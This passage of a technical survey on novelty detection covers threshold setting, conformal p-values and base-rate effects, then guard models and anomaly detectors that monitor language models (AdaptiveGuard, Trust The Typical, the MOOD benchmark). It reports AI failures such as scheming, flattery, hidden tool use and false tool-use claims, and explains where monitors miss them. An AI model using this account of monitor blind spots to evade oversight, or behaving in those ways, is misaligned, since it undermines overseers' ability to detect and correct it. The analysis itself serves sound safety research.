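One remedy is to keep what the detector learns from known anomalies separate from the rest. In *Catching Both Gray and Black Swans*, Ding, Pang and Shen (2022) train a network with four outputs. One learns from real anomalies and another from artificial ones, made by pasting altered pieces of normal images back into them. A third learns from how an image's features differ from those of normal reference images. The final score is the sum of these three minus the fourth, which measures normality. *Anomaly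 Heterogeneity Learning for Open-set Supervised Anomaly Detection* (2023) instead uses the few known anomalies to simulate many different distributions of anomalies, and trains on all of them.

Only a test that leaves whole kinds of anomaly out of training can show whether such remedies work. *Explainable Deep Few-shot Anomaly Detection with Deviation Networks* (2021) built 30 tests in which the labelled training anomalies are all of one kind and the test anomalies are all of other kinds. *Open-Set Supervised 3D Anomaly Detection* (2026) applies the same rule to industrial defects in 3D data.

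Wang and colleagues also ran such a test, removing every image with the same type of defect as the example. With one normal and one defective image as examples, IDEAL's AUROC on MPDD fell from 0.785 to 0.745. NAGL, an earlier method, relies more directly on similarity to the defective example, and its AUROC fell from 0.771 to 0.637. With no defective example, IDEAL scored 0.726 on the full test. If it would score about the same on the reduced test, adding one defective example raises its AUROC on unseen types of defect by about 0.02, rather than the 0.06 measured on the full test.

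## Setting the threshold and measuring the detector

Most of the comparisons so far have used AUROC, which does not require a threshold. A deployed detector needs one, and a designer with only normal data must choose it from the scores of normal inputs.

### From a score to an alarm

The designer keeps some normal inputs out of training and uses their novelty scores to set the threshold. A model tends to give its training inputs lower novelty scores than new normal inputs, so a threshold based on training scores would produce too many false alarms. The simplest threshold is a quantile of the held-out scores. For a false alarm rate of about 1%, it is the score that 1% of the held-out inputs exceed.

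A conformal p-value turns this into a guarantee for finite samples. With n held-out scores, the p-value of a new input is

p = (1 + number of held-out scores at least as high as the new one) / (n + 1),

and the detector flags the input if p is no higher than the target false alarm rate. With 999 held-out scores, an input that outscores all of them has a p-value of 1/1,000, or 0.001, which is the smallest possible. A designer who wants a false alarm rate of 0.01% therefore needs at least 9,999 held-out scores.

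The guarantee is that a normal input has at most a 1% chance of a p-value of 0.01 or less, and likewise for any other target. If the new input is normal, then it and the 999 held-out inputs are 1,000 draws of the same kind. Its score is equally likely to have any rank among them, so it has a 1% chance of being in the top ten. (Ties can only raise the p-value.)

This argument relies on the normal inputs being exchangeable, meaning that they are equally likely to arrive in any order. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, but drifting sensor readings are not. The argument doesn't depend on the quality of the score, so a detector that scored inputs at random would also meet the 1% target, but it would catch only 1% of novel inputs.

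Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021) point out in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* that the guarantee is an average over all the held-out samples a designer might have drawn. The actual false alarm rate for any one sample may be higher or lower. If scores are continuous, this rate follows a Beta distribution. With 999 held-out scores and a 1% target, its mean is 1% and its standard deviation is about 0.3 percentage points, and roughly one sample in twenty gives a rate above 1.6%.

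Bates and colleagues correct the p-values to account for unlucky samples, so that they are valid for the sample in hand with a probability the designer chooses, such as 90%. With 1,000 held-out scores, one correction raises the smallest possible p-value from 0.001 to about 0.0046, and a p-value of 0.025 to about 0.038. Fewer inputs then have p-values below any given target, so the detector misses more novelties.

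### When harmful inputs are rare

Even with a low false alarm rate, most alarms can be false if novelties are rare. Suppose a detector receives a million inputs, of which 100 are harmful novelties and the rest are normal. With a false alarm rate of 1% and a detection rate of 90%, it raises 9,999 false alarms and 90 true ones, so only 0.9% of its alarms are true. The next table shows the results for lower false alarm rates with the detection rate held at 90%. This is optimistic, because a detector with a higher threshold usually catches fewer novelties.

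| False alarm rate | False alarms | True alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,999 | 90 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 90 | 8.3% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 90 | 47% |
| 0.001% | 10 | 90 | 90% |

The share also depends on how common harmful inputs are. If they made up 10% of the million, the detector in the first row would raise 90,000 true alarms and 9,000 false ones, so 91% of its alarms would be real. Precision measured on a test set with many anomalies is therefore a poor estimate of precision where anomalies are rare. This example also leaves out harmless novelties, which would add more alarms.

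The detector in the first row may still be useful if a slower, more accurate check can examine the inputs it flags. It reduces a million inputs to about 10,000 and keeps 90 of the 100 harmful ones. Its flags alone would be a poor reason to block users, because about 99% of the flagged inputs are harmless.

### Testing many inputs at once

A designer can also directly limit the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of flagged inputs that are false alarms. The standard method is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. To keep the rate at or below 10% when testing m inputs, the procedure sorts their p-values from lowest to highest, finds the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most 0.1 × k/m, and flags the first k inputs.

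Bates and colleagues proved that the procedure still controls the false discovery rate with conformal p-values, even though these p-values all depend on the same held-out scores. If those scores happen to be low, every new input looks more novel than it should. The guarantee again holds only on average over held-out samples.

Other methods fail, including Fisher's combination test, which adds up the logarithms of the p-values in a batch to decide whether the batch contains any novelties. For a large batch three times the size of the held-out sample, a test designed to give a false alarm 5% of the time gives one 20.5% of the time. The false alarm rate approaches 50% as the batch grows further relative to the sample. Bates and colleagues provide a corrected version of the test.

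The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure needs a large held-out sample when novelties are rare. In the example with a million inputs, 999 held-out scores would give about 1,000 normal inputs the lowest possible p-value, 0.001. The procedure could flag inputs with that p-value only if there were at least 10,000 of them, so it would normally flag nothing. With 99,999 held-out scores, only about ten normal inputs would have the lowest p-value. If 90 of the harmful inputs also outscored every held-out input, the procedure could flag all 100. Few detectors separate harmful inputs from normal ones that well.

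### High AUROC and missed anomalies

AUROC measures how well a detector ranks inputs, but a good ranking is of little use if the threshold is badly placed. Robalino-Díaz, Cabrera-Andrade and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Structural impact of non-IID heterogeneity on federated behavioral anomaly detection*. Their detector was a logistic regression, not a one-class method, and was trained on labelled normal and anomalous records from networked sensors and medical devices. They trained one version on all the data together. They trained the other by federated learning, in which ten clients each trained a model on their own data and a server repeatedly averaged the models. Both versions flagged a record if its estimated probability of being anomalous was at least 0.5.

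| | Pooled training | Federated training | Federated, recalibrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.995 | 0.995 | 0.994 |
| Detection rate | 99.3% | 53.0% | 99.9% |
| False alarm rate | 6.7% | 0.2% | about 11.5% |

The federated model ranked records as well as the pooled model but missed 7,246 anomalies, compared with 101 for the pooled model. Averaging the clients' models lowered the estimated probabilities, especially for medical devices, so many anomalies fell below the 0.5 threshold but still ranked above most normal records. Robalino-Díaz and colleagues then applied Platt scaling, which fits a curve that converts scores into better probabilities. This restored the detection rate at the same threshold and left the ranking almost unchanged.

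Recalibration raised the detection rate on medical devices from 29% to 99%, but the published figures imply that the model then also flagged about 78% of the normal records. F1 rose from 0.450 to 0.975, but flagging every record would have given the same score, because 95% of the test records were anomalous. The AUROC may also be too high, because the input features apparently included the proportion of anomalous events in each record, which could reveal the label.

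A quantile threshold would avoid the original problem, as long as the designer recalculated it for the new model. If all the scores shrink but keep their order, the quantile shrinks with them and the detector flags the same inputs.

Even with sensible thresholds, detectors with similar AUROCs can differ in the share of their alarms that are real, which matters to whoever handles the alarms. *Learning to Classify DWDM Optical Channels from Tiny and Imbalanced Data* tested four one-class methods for detecting bad paths through optical fibre networks, and all four had AUROCs between 0.96 and 0.98. At detection rates up to about 90%, at least 70% of the alarms from the two best methods were real, compared with only 60% and 50% for the other two.

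### Choosing settings without anomalies

A designer also has to choose the method and its settings, such as the kernel width. Researchers commonly choose the settings that give the best AUROC on labelled anomalies, which a pure one-class method would not have. Marques, Swersky and colleagues (2023), in *On the evaluation of outlier detection and one-class classification*, compared 14 methods on data from 50 sources, first with settings chosen in this optimistic way and then with three substitutes that use only normal data:

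- Uniform objects: scatter artificial outliers evenly through a ball around the normal data, as Tax and Duin did.
- Perturbation: add random noise to normal inputs and treat the results as outliers.
- Data shifting: find the normal inputs at the edge of the data and push them outwards to make artificial outliers, then push all normal inputs inwards to make artificial normal ones.

Data shifting usually produced the best settings and uniform outliers the worst. With data shifting, the methods that had performed best under the optimistic procedure were still among the best by AUROC. Uniform outliers had worked well in the comparison by Burnaev and colleagues described earlier, but the test anomalies there were also uniform. Data shifting works less well in high dimensions, where the data are so sparse that nearly every input seems to lie at the edge.

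Another option is to combine several methods. Marques and colleagues ranked the test inputs by each of the 14 methods and scored each input by the sum of 1/(60 + rank) over the methods. The combination was statistically no better than the best individual methods, but its AUROC fell below 0.7 on only three data sources, compared with six for each of the two best individual methods. These three failures show that combining methods does not help if most of them miss the same anomalies.

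### Anomalies hidden in the training data

So far we have assumed that the normal data contain only normal inputs, but a log of normal operation may include a few unnoticed faults or attacks. According to Marques and colleagues, boundary methods can be quite sensitive to such anomalies, while reconstruction methods are more robust because they keep only the main patterns in the data.

Hidden anomalies in the held-out data also raise the threshold, even if every anomaly scores higher than every normal input. Suppose 20 of the 999 held-out inputs are unnoticed anomalies and the target false-alarm rate is 1%. The detector then flags an input only if at most nine held-out scores are as high as its own. A new anomaly of the same kind is equally likely to take any of 21 positions when ranked with the 20 hidden ones, and the detector flags it only in the top ten. The detection rate is therefore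 48% instead of 100%. The detector raises no false alarms, so the designer may well think it is working perfectly.

A common way to handle anomalies mixed into the normal data is to discard the highest-scoring few percent. Marques and colleagues allowed each method to leave out up to 15%. But if the data were clean, discarding the top 2% of held-out scores and then setting the threshold to flag 1% of the rest would give a false alarm rate of about 3%. It is safer to have someone inspect the highest-scoring inputs and remove only the real anomalies.

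### Which method wins

Marques and colleagues found that, with settings chosen in the optimistic way, the leading method depended on the data and the measure. The table shows average results for six of the 14 methods. A Gaussian mixture represents the density of normal data as a sum of Gaussians. The local outlier factor compares the density around an input with the density around its neighbours, and an isolation forest measures how few random splits separate an input from the rest. Subspace outlier degree detects outliers in subsets of the variables. The last column gives the Matthews correlation between the detector's decisions and the true labels, which is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect decisions.

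| Method | AUROC, one normal class | AUROC, several normal classes | AUROC, over 200 variables | AUROC, over 600 examples | Matthews correlation, one normal class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian mixture | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.37 |
| SVDD | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.32 |
| Local outlier factor | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Isolation forest | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.47 |
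| Subspace outlier degree | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.49 |
| Deep SVDD | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.38 |

SVDD had the best average rank by AUROC when one class was normal, but was one of the two worst methods by Matthews correlation. It ranked inputs well but put its boundary in the wrong place. Part of the drop may be because Marques and colleagues chose settings by AUROC, which doesn't depend on the threshold.

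The relative performance of the methods also varies greatly between data sets, which average scores don't show. On fetal heart recordings, the Gaussian mixture had an AUROC of 0.98 and SVDD 0.65, but on a set of cancer data the Gaussian mixture scored 0.51 and SVDD 0.75. Only 13 data sets had more than 600 examples, and on those no method was significantly better than any other. The Gaussian mixture and SVDD are reasonable methods to try first, but the evidence does not support choosing either without testing it on the data at hand.

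How a benchmark defines novelty can determine which detector scores best. In one experiment, Marques and colleagues drew artificial data from several Gaussians and labelled the points furthest from each centre as outliers. The Gaussian mixture model had an AUROC of 0.99, which is unsurprising because its assumptions matched how the data and labels were made.

Most benchmarks instead take a data set with several classes and declare whole classes novel. This is convenient, but it makes novelties far too common and often too easy to detect. In the CIFAR-10 test described earlier, 9,000 of the 10,000 test images are novel. A mediocre detector with a 10% false alarm rate and a 50% detection rate would raise 4,500 true alarms and 100 false ones, so 98% of its alarms would be true. With 100 novelties in a million inputs, only 0.05% of its alarms would be true.

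AUROC is unaffected by the proportion of novelties, which is one reason to prefer it on such benchmarks. However, Hayashi and colleagues criticise most one-class research for relying on AUROC and so overlooking the choice of threshold, which they regard as the field's main challenge. Marques and colleagues also discarded tasks on which no method reached an AUROC of 0.5, which makes the averages look better by removing the cases where every method failed.

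In *One-Class Anomaly Detection for Industrial Applications*, Paolini, Dini and colleagues (2025) tested four methods on live traffic between a file server and three small computers. They trained each method on normal traffic from four public collections, none of which came from their own network.

| Training collection | One-class SVM | Autoencoder | Variational autoencoder | Isolation forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
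| UNSW-NB15 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.91 |
| NSL-KDD | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| CICIDS 2017 | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.82 |
| TON-IoT | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.79 |

The methods' F1 scores differed by 0.02 to 0.06 when trained on the same collection, while changing the collection altered a single method's score by 0.09 to 0.12. The choice of normal data therefore mattered more than the choice of method. The autoencoder was always best or joint best and the isolation forest always last, but all the tests used the same small network. The isolation forest was the fastest, taking 1.3 milliseconds per packet compared with 5.3 for the variational autoencoder.

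Paolini and colleagues report false alarm rates from 3.8% to 12%. The highest came from a one-class SVM trained on NSL-KDD with ν set to 5%. The normal data in NSL-KDD came from simulated 1990s traffic, so there was little reason to expect that 5% to hold on a modern network. About 44% of the test packets were attacks, though the published counts of normal and attack packets add up to about 9,000 fewer than the stated total. With this share of attacks, the autoencoder trained on UNSW-NB15 had a precision of 94%. If one packet in 10,000 were an attack, the same false alarm and detection rates would give a precision of about 0.2%.

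### Guaranteeing a detection rate

Setting the threshold at a quantile of the normal scores controls only the false alarm rate. In *Open Category Detection with PAC Guarantees*, Liu and colleagues show how to guarantee a detection rate by also using an unlabelled sample that contains some novelties and an upper bound on their share of that sample.

Let π be the share of novelties in the unlabelled sample. For any threshold, let F₀ be the fraction of normal inputs that the detector accepts, F_m the fraction of unlabelled inputs it accepts, and F_a the fraction of novelties it accepts. The unlabelled sample is a mixture, so F_m = (1 − π)F₀ + πF_a, which gives

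F_a = [F_m − (1 − π)F₀] / π.

The designer can measure F₀ on clean data and F_m on the unlabelled sample, then calculate the miss rate, F_a, without identifying any novelties. Suppose 10% of the unlabelled inputs are novel, and a threshold accepts 96% of clean inputs and 87% of unlabelled ones. Then F_a is (0.87 − 0.9 × 0.96)/0.1 = 0.06, so the detector catches 94% of the novelties. The algorithm chooses the highest threshold at which the estimated miss rate is at most a chosen value q, because a higher threshold means fewer false alarms.

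Dividing by π magnifies sampling errors. If the measured value of F_m were 87.5% instead of 87%, the estimated miss rate would be 11% instead of 6%. Liu and colleagues prove that the detection rate is at least 1 − q − ε with probability 1 − δ if the clean and unlabelled samples each contain more than

½ ln[2/(1 − √(1 − δ))] × (1/ε)² × ((2 − π)/π)²

inputs. With q, ε and δ all at 5%, this guarantees a detection rate of 90% with 95% confidence. It requires about 315,000 inputs in each sample if 10% of the unlabelled inputs are novel, and about 35 million if 1% are. For the earlier case of 100 novelties in a million, it would take about 350 billion. The bound is loose, and in experiments on the larger data sets the detection rate came close to its 95% target with between 5,000 and 14,000 inputs. With small samples and rare novelties it often fell short.

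The guarantee holds no matter how poor the detector is, but a poor detector raises more false alarms. The false alarm rate ranged from 3.6% to 26.9% on six standard data sets and was even higher on two image data sets.

The designer needs only an upper bound on π, as long as novelties tend to score at least as high as normal inputs. A loose bound can cause many more false alarms, though. When Liu and colleagues overstated π by up to one percentage point, the detection rate rose by 1 to 5 points and the false alarm rate by 1 to 34. Blanchard and colleagues proved that unlabelled data alone cannot provide a useful bound, so it has to come from outside knowledge, such as a biologist's estimate of how many insects in a sample belong to unfamiliar species.

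The guarantee still holds if the share of novelties changes after the designer sets the threshold, but the proof assumes that future novelties come from the same distribution as those in the unlabelled sample. Liu and colleagues therefore say that this sort of guarantee makes no sense against an adversary, who can choose inputs unlike any in the sample.

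## Monitoring language models with detectors trained on ordinary text

Companies that deploy language models often also run a guard model, a classifier trained on labelled safe and unsafe text to flag harmful prompts or responses. Like any two-class classifier, it may miss harmful text that looks different from its training examples. In *AdaptiveGuard*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025) tested Llama Guard, a well-known guard model, on 100 unsafe prompts in plain English and on versions rewritten with three attack methods. It caught 72% of the plain prompts but only 50%, 20% and 12% of the rewritten ones, depending on the attack method.

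A detector can instead learn what acceptable use looks like and flag departures from it. Its designer then needs only ordinary prompts, which are easy to collect, and no list of harms. In *Trust The Typical*, Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026) argue that adversarial prompts must depart from natural language to exploit a model's weaknesses, so they should fall outside the region that ordinary prompts occupy. This assumption about Q, the distribution of novel inputs, fits some harmful prompts better than others. A page of scrambled characters looks unlike an ordinary prompt, but someone can ask for help with a crime in the same plain English they would use to ask for help with a recipe.

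### How Trust The Typical scores a prompt

The method, called T3, starts from about 40,000 prompts that its designers treat as safe. The main text names three public collections as their source: Alpaca, Dolly and OpenAssistant. An appendix adds a fourth, Anthropic's HH-RLHF. T3 then works as follows:

1. Three text encoders each turn a prompt into an embedding, scaled to length 1. Prompts with similar meanings should lie close together.
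2. For each encoder, T3 computes four measures of how the prompt sits among its neighbours.
3. A Gaussian mixture or a one-class SVM, fitted to the resulting twelve numbers for safe prompts, gives a high novelty score to any prompt whose twelve numbers are unusual.

The four measures use m safe reference prompts and a batch of n test prompts. Each reference prompt is the centre of a ball whose radius is the distance to its k-th nearest neighbour among the other reference prompts. Each test prompt has a similar ball, with a radius equal to the distance to its k-th nearest neighbour in the batch.

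| Measure | Value for a test prompt | Depends on the rest of the batch? |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 1 if it lies in the ball of any reference prompt, otherwise 0 | No |
| Density | number of reference balls it lies in, divided by km | No |
| Recall | share of reference prompts that lie in its own ball | Yes |
| Coverage | 1 if any reference prompt lies in its own ball, otherwise 0 | Yes |

(Precision and recall have different meanings here from their usual ones in detection.)

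Ganguly and colleagues derive the expected values when the test prompts come from the same distribution as the reference prompts. For recall, they compare a test prompt's distance to one reference prompt with its distances to the n − 1 other test prompts. The reference prompt is equally likely to have any of the n ranks, so it has a k/n chance of being among the k nearest, and the expected recall is also k/n. Recall falls below k/n if safe prompts are scarce around the test prompt but other test prompts are common.

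### Detection results

The table gives results for some of the benchmarks, along with those of PolyGuard, a guard model.

| Harmful prompts from | AUROC, T3 with one-class SVM | AUROC, T3 with Gaussian mixture | AUROC, PolyGuard | FPR@95, T3 with one-class SVM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OffensEval (offensive posts) | 0.994 | 0.989 | 0.783 | 2.0% |
| Davidson (hate speech) | 0.991 | 0.987 | 0.879 | 3.5% |
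| Civil Comments (toxic comments) | 0.968 | 0.925 | 0.790 | 17.2% |
| AdvBench | 0.958 | 0.968 | 0.867 | 17.3% |
| JailbreakBench | 0.862 | 0.759 | 0.790 | 45.4% |
| HarmBench | 0.810 | 0.758 | 0.860 | 58.5% |
| BeaverTails | 0.608 | 0.728 | 0.807 | 87.6% |
| XSTest | 0.580 | 0.679 | 0.801 | 87.6% |

T3 did very well on toxic posts and comments. On the last five benchmarks, which test harmful requests and attacks, its results ranged from excellent to barely better than chance. The choice between the one-class SVM and the Gaussian mixture also affected the results. Neither was consistently better, and a designer with only safe prompts could not have known which to use.

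The improvement over existing tools is smaller than the paper's summary suggests. The summary compares T3's FPR@95 (2.0% on OffensEval and 3.5% on Davidson) with that of "the best baseline", a guard model called DuoGuard (75.2% and 61.7%). But the paper also reports lower rates than DuoGuard's for Perspective API, a service that scores toxic comments (51.7% and 10.7%). On Civil Comments, Perspective API slightly outperformed T3, with an AUROC of 0.971.

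Ganguly and colleagues define FPR@95 as the false alarm rate when the detector catches 95% of harmful prompts, but their figures are probably the share of harmful prompts missed when 95% of safe prompts pass. One test used 46 harmful prompts and 250 safe ones, and the reported FPR@95 of 4.35% matches 2 out of 46 but no whole number out of 250. Another test used 600 harmful prompts and 1,500 safe ones, and the reported 22.17% matches 133 out of 600 but no whole number out of 1,500. On that reading, T3 caught 98% of the OffensEval posts while flagging 5% of safe prompts. This is still a good result, but 5% is a high false alarm rate for a service that receives millions of harmless prompts.

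### Source and style

For almost every benchmark, the harmful prompts come from the benchmark, while the safe ones come from the same collections as the training data. For example, OffensEval consists of social media posts, while the safe prompts are mostly instructions to an assistant. A harmless post about football might look just as novel as an offensive one, but the test includes no harmless posts, so a detector that flagged everything written like a social media post would get an excellent score.

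The same problem affects the results on specialised topics and other languages. T3 had an AUROC above 0.995 on policy violations in computer code and human resources, and between 0.977 and 0.982 on toxic prompts in each of 14 languages when it used the one-class SVM. Ganguly and colleagues conclude that harmful content has a consistent geometric signature across topics and languages. But T3 could have flagged many of these prompts because of their topic or language, and ruling this out would require testing it on harmless prompts on the same topics and in the same languages.

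One benchmark, WildGuardMix, included harmless prompts, but the evaluation took its safe examples from the usual collections. The evaluation also counted any prompt that WildGuardMix labelled adversarial as harmful, even if it was harmless. On the human-labelled part of WildGuardMix, T3's best AUROC was 0.888.

Two tests come closer to separating harm from source. The first uses HH-RLHF, a collection of response pairs labelled by which one people preferred. Preferred responses counted as safe and rejected ones as harmful. T3's AUROC was about 0.5, and no other method did noticeably better. Ganguly and colleagues blame the data, because the preferred responses contain a lot of toxic text and closely resemble the rejected ones. This is a fair objection, and a response can also be rejected without being harmful. But the appendix lists HH-RLHF among the sources of T3's safe training data.

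OR-Bench provides better evidence. It contains safe prompts that models tend to refuse because they sound harmful, along with prompts that a model should refuse. According to an appendix, T3 trained on 3,500 of the safe prompts for this test, so its training data and both kinds of test prompt came from the same benchmark. Its AUROC was 0.934 with the one-class SVM and 0.911 with the Gaussian mixture. T3 can evidently detect more than a change of source, at least when it trains on safe prompts that resemble the harmful ones.

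On OR-Bench, Llama Guard had a lower AUROC (0.891) than both versions of T3 but a better FPR@95, 14.8% compared with 25.2% and 22.2%. Ganguly and colleagues suspect that Llama Guard overfits to this sort of data, but T3 was the system trained on OR-Bench prompts for the test. If the FPR@95 figures are really miss rates, they do not measure how often each system refuses safe prompts, which is what OR-Bench is for.

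T3 also detected 44 of 46 attack prompts disguised as harmless educational questions, if FPR@95 is read as a miss rate. The safe prompts in this test came from Dolly, so differences in writing style may again have helped. The choice of encoders also matters, since in a further comparison with larger encoders, T3 with a one-class SVM had an AUROC of only 0.89 to 0.90 on OffensEval and an FPR@95 of about 40%.

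### Help from other prompts in the batch

Recall and coverage depend on which other prompts are in the batch. Suppose k is 1 and the nearest safe reference prompt is at a distance of 0.5 from a test prompt. If the nearest other prompt in the batch is 0.8 away, the test prompt's ball contains the reference prompt and coverage is 1. If the batch also contains a paraphrase of the test prompt 0.1 away, the ball shrinks and coverage is 0, so the same test prompt looks more novel.

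An appendix to *Trust The Typical* shows how much T3 relies on this. The ranges cover four benchmarks.

| Measures used | AUROC | FPR@95 |
|---|---|---|
| Precision and density | 0.949 to 0.967 | 21% to 35% |
| Recall and coverage | 0.985 to 0.999 | 0.1% to 4% |
| All four | 0.997 to 1.000 | 0.1% to 1.6% |

Precision and density give a respectable detector by themselves, but the very low error rates come from the two measures that use the batch.

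These measures make T3 resemble the method of Blanchard and colleagues, which compares normal data with an unlabelled sample that contains novelties. For large samples, the recall of a prompt x is close to (k/n) × p(x)/b(x), where p and b are the densities of safe prompts and of the batch. Suppose harmful prompts are ten times as dense as safe ones around x. If the whole batch is harmful, recall falls to a tenth of its usual value, which is easy to notice. If only 1% of the batch is harmful, b(x) is 0.99p(x) + 0.01 × 10p(x), or 1.09p(x), and recall is still 92% of its usual value.

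The proofs about T3's ability to detect harmful prompts assume that the whole batch comes from the harmful distribution. In a real service, harmful prompts are usually rare and arrive mixed with ordinary ones, so recall and coverage may help much less. An attacker who sends many similar prompts at once would be easier to catch than one who sends a single prompt.

Results from simpler detectors also cast doubt on the idea that harmful prompts must be atypical. The Mahalanobis distance of a prompt's embedding from the safe average had an AUROC of 0.27 on AdvBench and 0.23 on XSTest, so the harmful prompts were usually closer to that average than other safe prompts were. T3 reached 0.96 on AdvBench using the same encoder and two others. Part of this improvement may come from the similarity of AdvBench prompts to each other, which lowers their recall and coverage.

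T3 is fast enough to use while a model is generating text. Ganguly and colleagues built it into vLLM, a program for running language models, and scored the text about every 20 tokens, in batches of 32 requests. This slowed generation by 1.5% for 500 prompts and 6% for 5,000. The test did not measure how well T3 detects harmful text in such small batches.

### Testing guard models on unseen failures

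Existing guard models were trained on so many kinds of harm that it is hard to find a new kind to test them on. In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) therefore trained their own guard models on a restricted dataset. Their benchmark, MOOD, has about 85,000 training conversations labelled safe or unsafe, and seven kinds of failure that appear only in testing. The underlying language models' pretraining data may include such failures, but the guard models are not trained on labelled examples of them.

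A language model searched samples of the training data for the seven kinds of failure. It usually found few matches, and Feng and colleagues attributed most of them to mistakes by the searching model. The highest match rate was 7.8%, for responses in which the assistant subtly tries to control the user.

MOOD sets every detector's threshold so that it flags 1% of safe conversations from the same source as the training data. The novelty detectors work alongside the guard model, and the combined score is

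guard score + λ × novelty score.

Feng and colleagues choose the largest λ that does not lower the detection rate for familiar kinds of harm, so the seven unseen kinds do not affect the choice.

One of the novelty scores is perplexity, which measures how surprising a text is to a language model, in this case one trained further on the safe conversations. If the model gives the tokens of a text the probabilities p₁, …, p_N, then in its usual form

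perplexity = exp(−(log p₁ + … + log p_N)/N).

If every token in a text has a probability of one half, the text has a perplexity of 2. The other novelty score is the Mahalanobis distance from the average safe conversation, computed from the guard model's internal features at the last token. The next table gives detection rates for guard models based on Gemma 2 9B, a language model with 9 billion parameters.

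| Kind of failure | Guard model alone | With perplexity | With Mahalanobis distance | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar harms | 90.8% | 91.1% | 91.3% | 91.1% |
| Jailbreaks (getting round safety training) | 46.3% | 61.1% | 64.7% | 70.0% |
| False claims about tool use | 0.6% | 0.1% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| Hidden tool use | 2.8% | 0.1% | 8.5% | 2.2% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.1% | 1.8% | 0.6% |
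| Scheming | 37.1% | 45.7% | 47.7% | 51.4% |
| Extreme flattery | 49.9% | 58.6% | 53.8% | 59.9% |
| Controlling the user | 82.7% | 88.1% | 87.8% | 89.7% |
| Published average | 38.8% | 43.1% | 44.8% | 45.7% |

The published averages include the familiar harms. On the seven unseen kinds, the guard model catches an average of 31.3% of failures, compared with 36.3% when combined with perplexity, 38.1% with Mahalanobis distance and 39.2% with both. Novelty detection therefore helps slightly more on unseen kinds than in the published averages, but even the best combination misses about three fifths of these failures.

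The guard model did best on attempts to control the user, probably because they resemble the harmful advice it trained on. It did worst on failures that involve tools or code. In the training data, tool calls always succeed and are labeled "safe", so the guard model has no basis for flagging a response that presents a failed call as successful.

Taking the highest score from five guard models instead of using just one didn't help either, because the five gave very similar scores and so made the same mistakes. The average was 37.1%.

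### Why the novelty scores miss some failures

Perplexity works best when much of a response is unusual. In an extremely flattering response, many words are improbable under a model trained on ordinary answers. But a false claim about a tool may depend on a few words in a long conversation. Suppose a conversation has 100 tokens, 99 with a probability of one half and one with a probability of 1 in 1,000. Its perplexity is 2.13, hardly more than the 2 it would have without the improbable token.

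The Mahalanobis distance depends on what the guard model's features represent. Feng and colleagues plotted the main directions of variation in a larger guard model's features. Familiar conversations lay mostly along a line from safe to unsafe, and flattering or controlling responses lay near the same line, so the distance added little to the guard model's own classification. Conversations with tools or code lay further from the line. Detection rates for these conversations rose most in relative terms, but from almost zero. Training on labels may have discarded other differences, as with the network trained on airplanes, cats and trucks.

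Adding the two scores has another drawback. If the guard model is confident that a conversation is safe, its low score can cancel out a moderately high novelty score.

The successful Mahalanobis detector relies on labelled unsafe conversations, so it is not a pure one-class method. It measures distance only from safe conversations, but it uses features that the guard model learned from labelled examples of both kinds. When Feng and colleagues used features from the original pretrained model instead, the published average was between 39.3% and 40.0%, hardly better than the 38.8% of the guard model alone. Most of the gain on unfamiliar harms therefore depended on features learned from labelled examples of familiar ones.

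The benefit also depends on the threshold. Adding the Mahalanobis distance raised the average detection rate from 44.1% to 56.3% at a false alarm rate of 2%, but only from 33.7% to 34.9% at 0.5%. Novelty detection helped least at the very low false alarm rates that a service needs when harmful conversations are rare.

### Novelty detectors compared with bigger models and more labels

Novelty detection can substitute for a bigger guard model while using less compute. In the Qwen2.5 family, a 1.5-billion-parameter guard model with both novelty scores averaged 36.7%, while a 32-billion-parameter model without them averaged 36.0%. The results for Gemma 2 are less encouraging. Adding both scores to the 27-billion-parameter version raised its average only from 40.4% to 40.8%, although the Mahalanobis distance alone raised it to 43.0%. Feng and colleagues suspect that they trained this version poorly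 because they used the same settings for every size.

Another option is to train the guard model on more kinds of harm. For each of the seven kinds of failure, Feng and colleagues trained a guard model on the original data and the other six kinds, then tested it on the one left out.

| Kind left out of training | Original guard model with both novelty scores | Guard model trained on the other six kinds |
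|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 70.0% | 61.2% |
| False claims about tool use | 0.7% | 30.7% |
| Hidden tool use | 2.2% | 40.7% |
| Insecure code | 0.6% | 1.9% |
| Scheming | 51.4% | 81.6% |
| Extreme flattery | 59.9% | 58.2% |
| Controlling the user | 89.7% | 88.5% |

The average in the last column is 51.8%, compared with 39.2% for the guard model with novelty scores. Part of this advantage comes from similarities between the seven kinds. For instance, two involve deception about tools, so training on one helps with the other.

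To test whether variety itself helps, Feng and colleagues also trained separate guard models, each trained on one extra kind of failure, and counted a conversation as detected if any of them flagged it. For most kinds, this did about as well as training one model on all six together, so they conclude that variety does not reliably improve detection of unseen failures. However, the comparison favours the separate models. Each can flag 1% of safe conversations, so the six together may flag up to 6%, while the single model flags 1%.

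A developer could combine more labels with novelty detection by adding novelty scores to the more widely trained guard model. Neither approach helped much with detecting insecure code.

### Harmless conversations in Swahili

A novelty detector should also flag harmless inputs that are new to it. To measure this, Feng and colleagues machine-translated 500 safe conversations into Swahili. The guard model flagged none of them. It flagged 10.9% with perplexity and 98.4% with Mahalanobis distance. The false alarm rate on familiar conversations was still 1%.

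The detector flagged nearly all the harmless Swahili conversations but only 1.8% of the insecure code. How strongly it responds to a difference from its training text has little to do with how harmful that difference is.

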